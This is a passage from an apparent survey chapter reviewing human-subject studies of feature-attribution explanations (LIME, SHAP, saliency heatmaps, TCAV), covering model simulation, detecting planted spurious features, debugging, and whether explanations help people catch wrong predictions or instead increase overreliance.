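In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people use attribution scores to reach an answer. They listened to 20 students thinking aloud, then tested 335 online participants with cases about wine quality, personal income and types of forest. Each case had five features, and the model's two possible outputs had neutral names, such as "Type 1" and "Type 2".

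Some participants saw signed scores, shown as red and blue bars pointing towards one output or the other. Others saw unsigned scores, which kept only the support for the prediction by setting negative scores to zero. A third group saw no explanations. Everyone practised on ten cases with feedback. Those with explanations then predicted the model's output on 18 cases with the scores visible and 18 with them hidden, and everyone repeated the procedure once. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

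| | Wine | Income | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | neural network | boosted trees | boosted trees |
| Method | LIME | LIME | SHAP |
| No explanation | 61.3 | 68.4 | 58.0 |
| Signed scores visible | 83.8 | 85.8 | 94.7 |
| Signed scores hidden | 66.7 | 79.7 | 56.6 |
| Unsigned scores visible | 65.4 | 80.1 | 61.7 |
| Unsigned scores hidden | 69.1 | 73.7 | 58.6 |

Showing users signed attribution scores raised their accuracy at predicting the model's output by 17 to 37 percentage points over showing no explanation, and all three gains were statistically significant. Much of this improvement is leakage, because anyone who sees more blue than red in the score bars can tell what the output is. On the forest data, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 56.6% when users could no longer see the bars, slightly below the accuracy of the group that had never seen them.

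In a study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, the only significant advantage that remained after explanations were removed was for people trained with unsigned scores on the wine dataset. Signed scores gave no significant advantage on any of the three datasets, although the researchers write that people trained with explanations kept one. The comparison was weak because only about one in seven participants, or roughly 16 per dataset, was in the group without explanations. On income records, the group trained with LIME's signed scores was still 11 points ahead of that group. This matches the gain Hase and Bansal found with LIME on the same kind of records, so a real benefit on such records is plausible.

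The students who thought aloud read the explanations in several ways:

- *Adding the bars.* Everyone with signed scores did this, usually by comparing the largest bars and looking at the small ones only in close cases. Some with unsigned scores did it too, after guessing the direction of each feature from earlier cases.
- *Matching the important features.* A person looks at the features with the highest scores and recalls cases with similar values. If alcohol and sulphates matter for this wine, they look for an earlier wine with similar alcohol and sulphates.
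- *Matching a fixed set of features.* A person decides that certain features always matter and ignores the rest, along with the explanation.
- *Matching the scores alone.* A person looks for patterns such as "Type 1 when vinegar outranks alcohol". This ignores the values that produced the scores.

When signed scores were hidden, between 32% and 65% of online participants, depending on the dataset, seemed to keep adding up the effects they remembered. The rest relied on a fixed set of features. When unsigned scores were visible, 37% to 39% added up effects, and they were the most accurate. A further 22% to 35% relied on a fixed set of features, so they did not use the explanation they were shown. Removing negative scores, as Grad-CAM does, may therefore make an explanation harder to use as well as less complete.

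### A simulated reader

These percentages are inferences. CoAX is a computer model of a person reading explanations, and its developers assigned each participant the strategy that best reproduced their answers. For strategies based on memory, the simulated reader compares a new case x with each remembered case x′ and gives it the weight

$$S(x,x')=\frac{e^{-\alpha d(x,x')}}{\sqrt{t}}$$

where d is the distance between the cases on the features the reader attends to, t is the time since the reader saw x′, and α sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The probability of answering "Type 1" is the share of the total weight that belongs to remembered Type 1 cases.

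Suppose α = 10 and the reader remembers two cases. The Type 1 case is at distance 0.1 and four time steps old, so its weight is 0.37/2 = 0.18. The Type 2 case is at distance 0.2 and one time step old, so its weight is 0.14. The reader answers "Type 1" with about 58% probability. If the reader adds up the bars instead, the probability depends on the signed sum of the bars.

In the group with signed scores, the fitted model gave people's answers a typical probability of 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the best of three ordinary machine-learning models. This is a generous test, because the researchers fitted the model to the same answers. An ordinary neural network scored better for this group on a measure that penalises adjustable settings, although the published table marks CoAX as the winner. On income records, the simulated readers' average accuracy rose and fell with people's across conditions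 (correlation 0.99) but was 3 to 8 points lower. Random guessing best described 14% of participants.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also used the simulated readers to compare attribution methods. SHAP and LIME gave similar results, and input gradients did worst. They link the poor result partly to input gradients' lack of completeness. A reader who adds up the bars does better when they sum to the right answer, so this result follows largely from the strategy the simulation assumes. They present the result as a hypothesis to test on people.

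### Weights and rules

In *Rules or Weights?*, the same team (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour on all cases. The 340 participants saw a list of linear weights, a small decision tree, or a random mix of the two. Each explanation approximated a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms from six features, and agreed with it on 90% of the test cases.

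| Forward simulation | Weights | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Wine, explanation hidden | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Mushrooms, explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |

Both differences were statistically significant. The network's behaviour on wine was closer to linear, which probably favoured weights. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree. People with trees did much worse when they had to remember them, and their score on mushrooms fell from 78.7% to 63.9%. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. Every group had an explanation, so we cannot tell from the study how much either kind helped.

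Predicting the effect of a change was harder. Participants had to change one feature just enough to flip the network's output. For wine, they succeeded in 43.6% of trials after learning from weights and 26.8% after learning from trees. Careful participants with weights calculated the change they needed. One, who had to lower a total by 290, divided that by 90, the weight for a mushroom's height, and got a change of just over 3. Others adjusted the feature with the largest weight until the result felt right, or repeated a change they had made before. According to the fitted reader model, people with trees repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials, although this was the least accurate strategy.

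### Text and language models

Some recent work on text replaces the human reader with another model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains an agent to predict a language model's outputs, and uses how much explanations improve its predictions to estimate how useful they are to people. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) instead used GPT-5 mini as the predictor. A small language model answered a question about a passage, and an attribution method picked out the words or sentences that most influenced the answer. GPT-5 mini then predicted the small model's answer to another question about the same passage.

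The table gives the change in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring words | −0.3 | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Top-scoring sentence | +16.9 | +14.7 | +9.9 |
| Sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.8 | +8.1 |
| Top evidence, rewritten fluently | +1.7 | +2.4 | +2.2 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +22.3 | +18.4 |

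Isolated words barely helped people predict the model, and adding these words to the best sentence reduced the sentence's benefit. Fluent rewriting did not help either, which suggests that explanations should not be judged by how well they read.

Some of these gains may occur because the explanation helps answer the question, rather than because it provides knowledge of the model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of the other two models by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 points for predictions of Llama itself. A highlighted sentence could also help answer the question. When Hong and Roth trained a small model on the explanations, only step-by-step reasoning helped consistently. They leave open how closely either test matches human understanding.

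Poché and colleagues tested whether explanations helped four language models predict a model's outputs. The gains were usually small, and they were clearest on labels that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. With one of the four, Llama 3.1 8B, explanations usually made the predictions worse.

### What the successful cases have in common

People did best when a few familiar features appeared in every case and had similar effects each time. Someone who learns that a bathroom adds $350,000 can apply that to the next apartment, but knowing the weight of "bittersweet" in one review barely helps them predict the model's output for a review without the word. The advantage of decision trees on the mushroom task suggests that the explanation also has to suit the model.

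The effect of the number of features depends on what people have to predict. Eight coefficients were too many for people predicting a price in dollars, but *Rules or Weights?* found no significant difference between showing people three weights and showing them six. Those participants only had to choose between two outputs, so they could ignore small terms unless the total was close to the threshold.

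Many people may not benefit from attributions even under favourable conditions, as Baer and colleagues found with fully correct heatmaps. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 165 people (a third of those tested) from one study and 300 (almost half) from the other for failing comprehension checks. A lender cannot exclude applicants who misread a chart, so its customers may gain less than the participants who remained in these studies.

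The lender's formula shares the advantages of the successful cases because it has three familiar features with constant effects. To help applicants predict the result of a change, the lender could tell them that every €1,000 less debt adds 0.02 to the score, instead of showing them debt's SHAP score. None of these studies compared the two displays on the same model, so the lender would still have to test whether the plain rule works better.

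## Whether attributions help people find and fix a model's faults

To repair a model, someone has to notice that something is wrong, identify the cause, and change the model so that it improves. Suppose a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays has learned to rely on a tag that one hospital prints on its films. An engineer may notice that the heatmaps look odd without working out why, or may find the tag but retrain the model in a way that doesn't help. Evidence that attributions help with one of these steps is therefore only weak evidence that they help with the others.

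### Noticing a planted fault

The best-known success is a 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning then saw ten of its predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, both before and after seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions.

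| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Of the 15 students who had not mentioned snow, at least 13 did so after seeing the explanations. No group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change, though probably not most of it.

This fault was easy to find. Snow is easy to see and name, and both of the classifier's mistakes suggested that it was relying on snow. The students also knew that classifiers can pick up accidental patterns, and 12 of them had suspected the snow from the photographs alone. Colin and colleagues later used a version of the task to compare attribution methods.

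Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people could tell which of two text classifiers was worse. One was their classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism, which relied on words from message headers. The other was trained on the same posts with many misleading words removed.

| Accuracy | Original | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out posts | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Web pages about religion or atheism | 57.3% | 69.0% |

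Anyone who chose by accuracy on the held-out posts would have picked the wrong classifier. Most of the participants, who were recruited online, picked the right one after seeing explanations from both classifiers for six posts. Nobody did the task with the posts alone, so the experiment does not show how much the explanations added. Ribeiro and colleagues cite some indirect evidence that the explanations mattered. In an earlier study, people looked at many mistakes on the same collection of posts without noticing the problem.

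### Wrong labels are easier to spot than odd heatmaps

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The participants saw photographs, predicted labels and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

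Some of the models had faults that produced wrong labels. One was trained on randomly labelled pictures, one had a reset final layer, and one was tested on breeds that were not in its training data. Participants rejected these models, mostly because of the wrong labels and rarely because of the heatmaps.

Another faulty model was trained on pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles. The test pictures had the same backgrounds, so wrong labels were unlikely to reveal the fault. The table shows the average ratings.

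| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, participants became much more doubtful about the faulty model, but with Integrated Gradients they rated it slightly higher than the sound one. All three methods used the same photographs, so the maps probably caused the difference. For each method, most participants said the map did not highlight what they expected, yet some participants would still have sold the model.

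This difference did not show up in a computed score. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each method's maps matched the known answer on a similar classifier, which told birds from dogs by their backgrounds. All three methods scored between 0.83 and 0.85, where 1 means identical.

They also caution that participants may have relied on the labels because most people can recognise dogs. Someone who can't check the labels might pay more attention to the heatmaps. But heatmaps are a poor way to find labelling errors. When a network was trained on a picture with the wrong label, its heatmap for that picture looked much like the one from a network trained with the right label, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99.

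### Faults that nobody suspects

In the husky experiment, people could see the snow in the pictures they examined. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the case where the user does not know which spurious feature to look for and may never see an example of it. They planted three spurious features in training pictures: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on a feature, they added it to pictures of other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with it. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time and sound if it happened less than 10%.

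The table shows how similar the heatmaps were in three comparisons, for models that estimated age from hand X-rays. Unrelated pictures score close to 0. The study treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag present: faulty model's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
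| Tag present: sound model's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag absent: faulty model's map and sound model's map | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that heatmaps can reveal the tag if the developer examines an X-ray that has one. The second shows that they also tend to highlight the tag when the model ignores it, so a bright tag is weak evidence of a fault. Guided backpropagation had the highest score in both rows. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly argues, based on watermarks and image brightness, that what explanations highlight depends on how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

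Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the third row that the maps would not alert a developer who has only X-rays without tags. The evidence is clearest for guided backpropagation. The other methods' maps for the two models were only weakly similar by the study's own scale. But a difference between maps need not point to a tag, and a developer with one model has no sound version to compare it with. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious features.

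In the second part of the 2022 study, 200 people rated how likely they would be to deploy a dog classifier, again from 1 to 5. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious features. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested two other methods. One finds influential training examples. The other, TCAV, measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects a prediction. The table shows median ratings.

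| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had no warning, those with SmoothGrad rated the faulty model a point lower than those without explanations, and both groups rated the sound model the same. The lower rating is a useful hint of trouble, but it was still a neutral 3, which would not stop a deployment. Only people who had a warning and used TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model. TCAV requires the user to name the suspected concept in advance, so it cannot help someone who doesn't already suspect one.

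A developer who already suspects the tag can test it more directly by pasting it onto other X-rays and checking whether the predictions change. The researchers used this test to establish which models were faulty. The limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for complete and linear attributions don't apply to it. Attributions would be most valuable for suggesting a cause that nobody had thought of, but the evidence that they help in this way is weak.

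Looking at many heatmaps together may help people find a model's faults. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each picture into segments, averages the heatmap within each segment and collects the results in a table. This can reveal a watermark that recurs in only a few pictures and in different places. In the paper's tests, the method detected planted shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the pictures.

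A shortcut is also easier to find when it always appears in the same place. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier trained on pictures of cars with a small white square in the top-left corner and pictures of cats without it. On test pictures with no square, the brightest point still fell in that corner 92% of the time for Grad-CAM and 56% of the time for the plain gradient. The network may rely on the corner even when it is empty, since a missing square is evidence for a cat. A developer who repeatedly saw the same empty corner highlighted would have good reason to investigate, but the pattern would be less clear if the square's position had varied between training pictures.

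### Data scientists who explained the fault away

An accurate plot of a fault may not help if the reader finds an innocent explanation for the fault. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults in US census records that a model used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. For 10% of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with the average, 38, as analysts sometimes do with missing values. The model's predictions then spiked at age 38, and the plots showed the spike.

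The researchers gave the model to 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Five used SHAP plots, and six used a *generalised additive model*, which adds up one curve per feature, so that plots of the curves show the model itself. The researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a fault. Four of the 11 noticed the spike at 38, three noticed that two columns held the same information about education, and one noticed that the data used three names for the same type of employer. One person with SHAP ran a further check on age, got the same pattern and concluded "All's good!" On average, the participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

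Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Only 5.6% could accurately explain the score axis on a plot for a single prediction, and 55% did not understand it at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels. About two thirds still rated the model as ready to deploy.

For about half the participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. This lowered participants' confidence in the model but did not significantly change their confidence in the explanations or their willingness to deploy the model. Participants read the additive model's plots more accurately than SHAP's, though the two tools explained different models and used different charts. Those with more machine-learning experience read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model. In a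 later paper, Kaur et al. (2024) write that several studies found misuse and overtrust among both practitioners and laypeople.

### Deleting words and retraining

Once a person has identified irrelevant features, the simplest repair is to delete them and retrain the model. The person then examines explanations of the new model and repeats the process if other faults appear. The final test has to use data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. In the newsgroup example, cleaning the posts lowered accuracy on held-out posts by 5.4 points but raised it on web pages by 11.7 points, so someone who ran only the usual test on held-out posts would have concluded that the repair made the model worse.

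Ribeiro and colleagues tried this with people who had no expertise in machine learning. They started from the classifier that scored 57.3% on the web pages. Ten people each saw explanations for ten posts, with ten words per post, and marked words to delete. Retraining without the words each person marked produced ten new classifiers. Five more people corrected each of these, and another five corrected each of the resulting 50, which gave 250 classifiers. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the final figure is shown only in a plot. Each sequence of three corrections took less than 11 minutes of human work.

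The choice of posts mattered too. Some people saw random posts, and others saw posts selected by *submodular pick*, which looks for a small set whose explanations cover as many important words as possible. For example, if LIME highlights both "Posting" and "Host" in each of two posts and "God" in a third, submodular pick selects the third post and one of the first two. People who saw these selections deleted 200 words on average, compared with 157 for people who saw random posts, and produced better classifiers.

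The experiment shows that the whole process works, but not that it needs LIME. The attributions drew people's attention to the word "Posting", and people already knew that it has nothing to do with religion. A simple count of the words in each class might have drawn their attention to it too, but the experiment had no group that marked words from such a list.

### Explaining corrections back to the model

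In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues gave users finer control. Their program, EluciDebug, sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders. It showed the words behind each prediction and sized them by how strongly they favoured one folder over the other. Users could label messages, add or remove words, and drag a bar to change a word's importance.

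The classifier estimated how likely a word is to appear in a folder as

$$\Pr(\text{word}\mid\text{folder})=\frac{p+F}{\sum p+\sum F}$$

where F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, p is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1, and the sums run over all the words the classifier uses. Dragging a bar changed p. Suppose there are ten such words, which occur 100 times in the hockey messages, and "goal" occurs once. Its probability is (1 + 1)/(10 + 100), or about 2%. If the user raises p for "goal" to 11, the probability becomes (11 + 1)/(20 + 100), or 10%. The explanation described the classifier exactly, and a correction took effect at once.

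In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that started with ten labelled messages. Forty used the full program, while 37 could only label messages and saw no explanations. The table shows F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and fall as false alarms or misses increase.

| | Labels only | Explanations and word editing |
|---|---|---|
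| Messages labelled, on average | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with the classifier's selected words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

People with the full program built better classifiers when the vocabulary was limited, and needed far fewer labels. In the second comparison, Kulesza and colleagues retrained the classifiers using every word in the labelled messages. The labels-only group's classifiers then performed better, because that group had supplied almost four times as many labels. When both groups had given the same amount of feedback, the labels-only group's classifiers never performed better. Explanatory debugging is therefore most promising where labelled examples are scarce or users have little time.

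The study cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the editing tools, because one group had both and the other had neither. Whenever people added or reweighted a word, they also gave the classifier new information. A third group with the editing tools but no explanations would have shown how much the explanations contributed. People with the full program also scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked, but they could see a chart of important words while they answered.

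### Penalising attributions during training

Deleting a feature is harder in images, where a watermark may cover different pixels each time. Another option is to have people mark the irrelevant region in each training picture and then penalise the model for relying on it. Adebayo and colleagues cite several methods of this kind, including one that Ross and colleagues published in 2017. In its basic form, training minimises

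$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\sum_{i\in M}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

where M is the set of marked features and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient here is the same one that a saliency map displays.

An invented example shows how the penalty works. An X-ray model computes w₁s + w₂m and predicts disease if the result is positive, where s is 1 if a genuine sign of disease is present and −1 if not, and m is 1 if a watermark is present and −1 if not. Half the patients are ill, and the genuine sign gives the right diagnosis for 80% of each group. The watermark matches the diagnosis perfectly in the training data but appears at random in a new hospital. Minimising the squared error plus λw₂² in training gives the following results.

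| λ | Weight of the sign | Weight of the watermark | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy in the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 80% | 80% |

The strong penalty raises accuracy in the new hospital from 50% to 80%. The weaker one halves the watermark's gradient but changes no predictions, so a developer who checked that repair by looking at a heatmap would wrongly think the model had improved.

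People contribute the marked region here, and they can mark a watermark without ever seeing an attribution. A fair test would therefore use the same marks in a simpler repair, such as painting over the marked pixels. How the training uses the marks also matters. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) compared ordinary training, a gradient penalty and its own method on three datasets with spurious features, and its own method performed best on all three.

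Another 2025 paper, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, uses a control to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra data. The method generates altered pictures, and a teacher decides which to add to the training set. In the control, a "random teacher" accepts or rejects each picture by chance. If the model improved just as much with the random teacher, the extra pictures would explain the gain. Studies of attributions could do the same by replacing people's marks with random marks of the same size.

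### Repairing language models

With language models, developers can often change the prompt instead of retraining. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) scored how much each token in a prompt contributed to a wrong token in the model's output. Masking about two of the top-scoring tokens, on average, was enough to stop the model from producing the wrong token. The paper suggests that developers use heatmaps of these scores to decide which parts of a prompt to rewrite. This is a promising way to locate the cause of an error, but the changed prompt may lead to a different wrong answer, and developers still have to find wording that keeps the prompt's meaning.

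Some studies have asked people for their opinions of such explanations. In *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2025), 89% of practitioners agreed that an explanation tool for code-writing models could be useful for fine-tuning them. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) had participants judge six attributions for code that GPT-4.1 nano wrote or summarised. It also cites a finding by Li and colleagues that developers often think explanations don't match their own reasoning. The ratings in the earlier studies showed that people can like an explanation that doesn't help them. A stronger test would give developers the same failing prompts with and without attributions, then count how many they repair in a fixed time and how many of the repairs still work on new inputs.

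## Whether attributions help people catch wrong predictions

Loan officers who must accept or overrule a model's recommendation benefit from an explanation only if it helps them tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

*Team accuracy* is the share of cases that the person and the model together get right. If it is higher than the accuracy of either one alone, researchers call this *complementary performance*. If the model alone is more accurate than the team, the person would get more cases right by accepting all of its predictions.

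Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, separate two ways of going wrong. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong recommendation, and *underreliance* is rejecting a correct one. Suppose the model is right in a share p of cases, people accept a share o of its wrong recommendations, and they reject a share u of its correct ones. For yes-or-no decisions,

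$$\text{team accuracy}=p(1-u)+(1-p)(1-o).$$

In this invented example, loan officers judge 100 applications, and the model is right about 80 of them.

| | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Agreement with the model | 72 | 86 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 78 |
| Model errors caught | 12 | 6 |

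Explanations raise both agreement and accuracy, but the officers catch half as many errors as they do without them. They would have made more correct decisions, 80 in total, if they had accepted every prediction.

An explanation can produce such a gain without containing any information. If it raises acceptance of correct and wrong recommendations equally, by d percentage points, team accuracy changes by (2p − 1)d, where p is the model's accuracy. With a model that is right 80% of the time, a chart that raises both acceptance rates by 10 points adds 6 points of accuracy. The gain depends on the model staying accurate. If the economy changed and the lender's model were right only half the time, officers with the acceptance rates in the table would be right in 70% of cases without explanations and 60% with them.

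### Highlighted words in reviews

Many early studies reported that explanations improved decisions, but they used models that were much more accurate than the participants. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight such studies, and people working with the model did not outperform the model alone in any of them. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 51% accurate, the model alone was 87% accurate, and people working with the model were 75% accurate.

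Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 completed each condition. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test. Everyone who had the model's help saw its recommendation and confidence. For the reviews, some also saw LIME's highest-scoring words highlighted in the text. The explanations for the law questions were short written arguments, so only the review tasks tested attributions.

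On beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the model alone 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%, clearly better than either alone. Highlighting the evidence for the predicted label gave 88%, which was not significantly different. The highlights made no significant difference on book reviews either, and replacing the words LIME selected with phrases one of the researchers picked by hand did not significantly help.

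The averages combine opposite effects on beer reviews and law questions, where explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, people shown highlights did about 5% better than the confidence-only group when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes on books were obvious, so people learned to rely on it less. However, all participants judged the same reviews, and the model was wrong about only eight in each set, so a few unusual reviews could have produced either pattern.

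They also tried highlighting the evidence for both labels. This made people less willing to accept recommendations the model was unsure about, but it did not raise overall accuracy. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found a related problem when people used a model to estimate house prices. Those who saw the model's coefficients corrected its inflated estimate less than those who did not.

### Heatmaps for wrong labels

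For images, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can recognise a wrong prediction from its heatmap. Unlike an earlier study by Nguyen and colleagues, it hid the class names so that participants could not simply judge whether the name fitted the picture. In one task, people saw a picture with one heatmap and said whether they believed the prediction. In another, they saw heatmaps for four possible classes and tried to pick the correct class, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Fifty people took part in each study. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM.

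| | Birds | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions believed | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Wrong predictions believed | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Correct class picked, model right | 71.2% | 51.2% |
| Correct class picked, model wrong | 26.4% | 30.0% |

With equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions, the belief rates for birds amount to 52.6% accuracy, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. When the model misidentified a bird, people could often tell from the heatmaps which class it had chosen (53.6%), but not which class was right.

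The heatmaps were poor at helping participants tell right predictions from wrong ones, as the study's figures show. Kim and colleagues also conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. The figures don't quite establish this, because no group judged the predictions without heatmaps, and people may believe most predictions because they expect computers to be right. Participants still valued explanations. Across all the methods tested, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

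Baer and colleagues review three experiments with deliberately wrong or inconsistent explanations, which made people's decisions worse in all three. In the one on identifying birds, non-experts' decisions worsened the most.

### Professional fraud analysts

Online workers have little at stake and no expertise, so they may not represent professionals. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real payments to an online retailer. The analysts saw only payments that the retailer's model was uncertain about. As in the fraud study that Martin and colleagues describe, they worked first with the transaction data alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with six-feature explanations added as well. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for tree-based models.

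The analysts' accuracy was 62.0% with the data alone and fell to 51.0% when they also saw the score. With explanations added, it was 59.7% for SHAP, 58.6% for LIME and 56.5% for TreeInterpreter, but none of these differed significantly from 51.0%. The analysts also saw the explanations last, when they had had more time to get used to the score. Half of the payments in the experiment were fraudulent, a far higher share than in the analysts' normal work.

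Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the study with the same analysts and a more realistic design. They used the true fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague, and had them review 500 payments per condition instead of 200 or 300. They also added two control explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. They describe the earlier study's gain from explanations as statistically significant, although the original paper does not.

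They also replaced accuracy as the main measure with the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. They valued an approved legitimate order at four times its price to account for future purchases. Blocking a legitimate order loses 0.8 times its price, and approving a fraudulent one costs three times its price. Suppose an analyst reviews ten $100 orders, one of them fraudulent. Approving all ten is 90% accurate and loses $300 of a possible $3,600, or 8.3%. Blocking the fraudulent order and one legitimate order is also 90% accurate but loses $80, or 2.2%.

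| Shown to the analysts | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 66 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 |

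This time the score made analysts faster and more accurate. Compared with the score alone, no explanation method significantly changed the revenue lost, the accuracy or the share of frauds caught, and the real explanations did no better than the controls. SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts, by about 15 seconds per case. Yet analysts reported being certain of their decision in 27% to 36% of cases with the three real methods, compared with 24% with the score alone.

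The accuracy column is a poor guide because someone who approved every payment would have been right 85% of the time. The 10-point drop in the share of frauds caught with explanations is more worrying. With about 75 frauds in each condition, this could easily be chance, but a retailer would want to rule out a real drop before adding the charts. Three analysts are also too few to represent the profession.

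### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is a choice, and that explanations can change it. People compare the effort of checking a recommendation with the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of accepting the recommendation unchecked.

Suppose a wrong answer is as bad for someone as losing 60 seconds of work, and the model is wrong 20% of the time. Accepting answers without checking then loses an average of 12 seconds per answer. If doing the task takes 30 seconds and checking the explanation takes 25, accepting is the best option. If the explanation takes 8 seconds to check and reveals every error, checking is best. More serious errors also favor checking. If a wrong answer is as bad as losing 200 seconds of work, accepting loses an average of 40, so even the 25-second check is worthwhile.

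They tested this idea on 731 people, who looked for the exits of mazes with advice from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations did not reduce overreliance, which matches most earlier studies. On harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, and did so more when they were easier to understand. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

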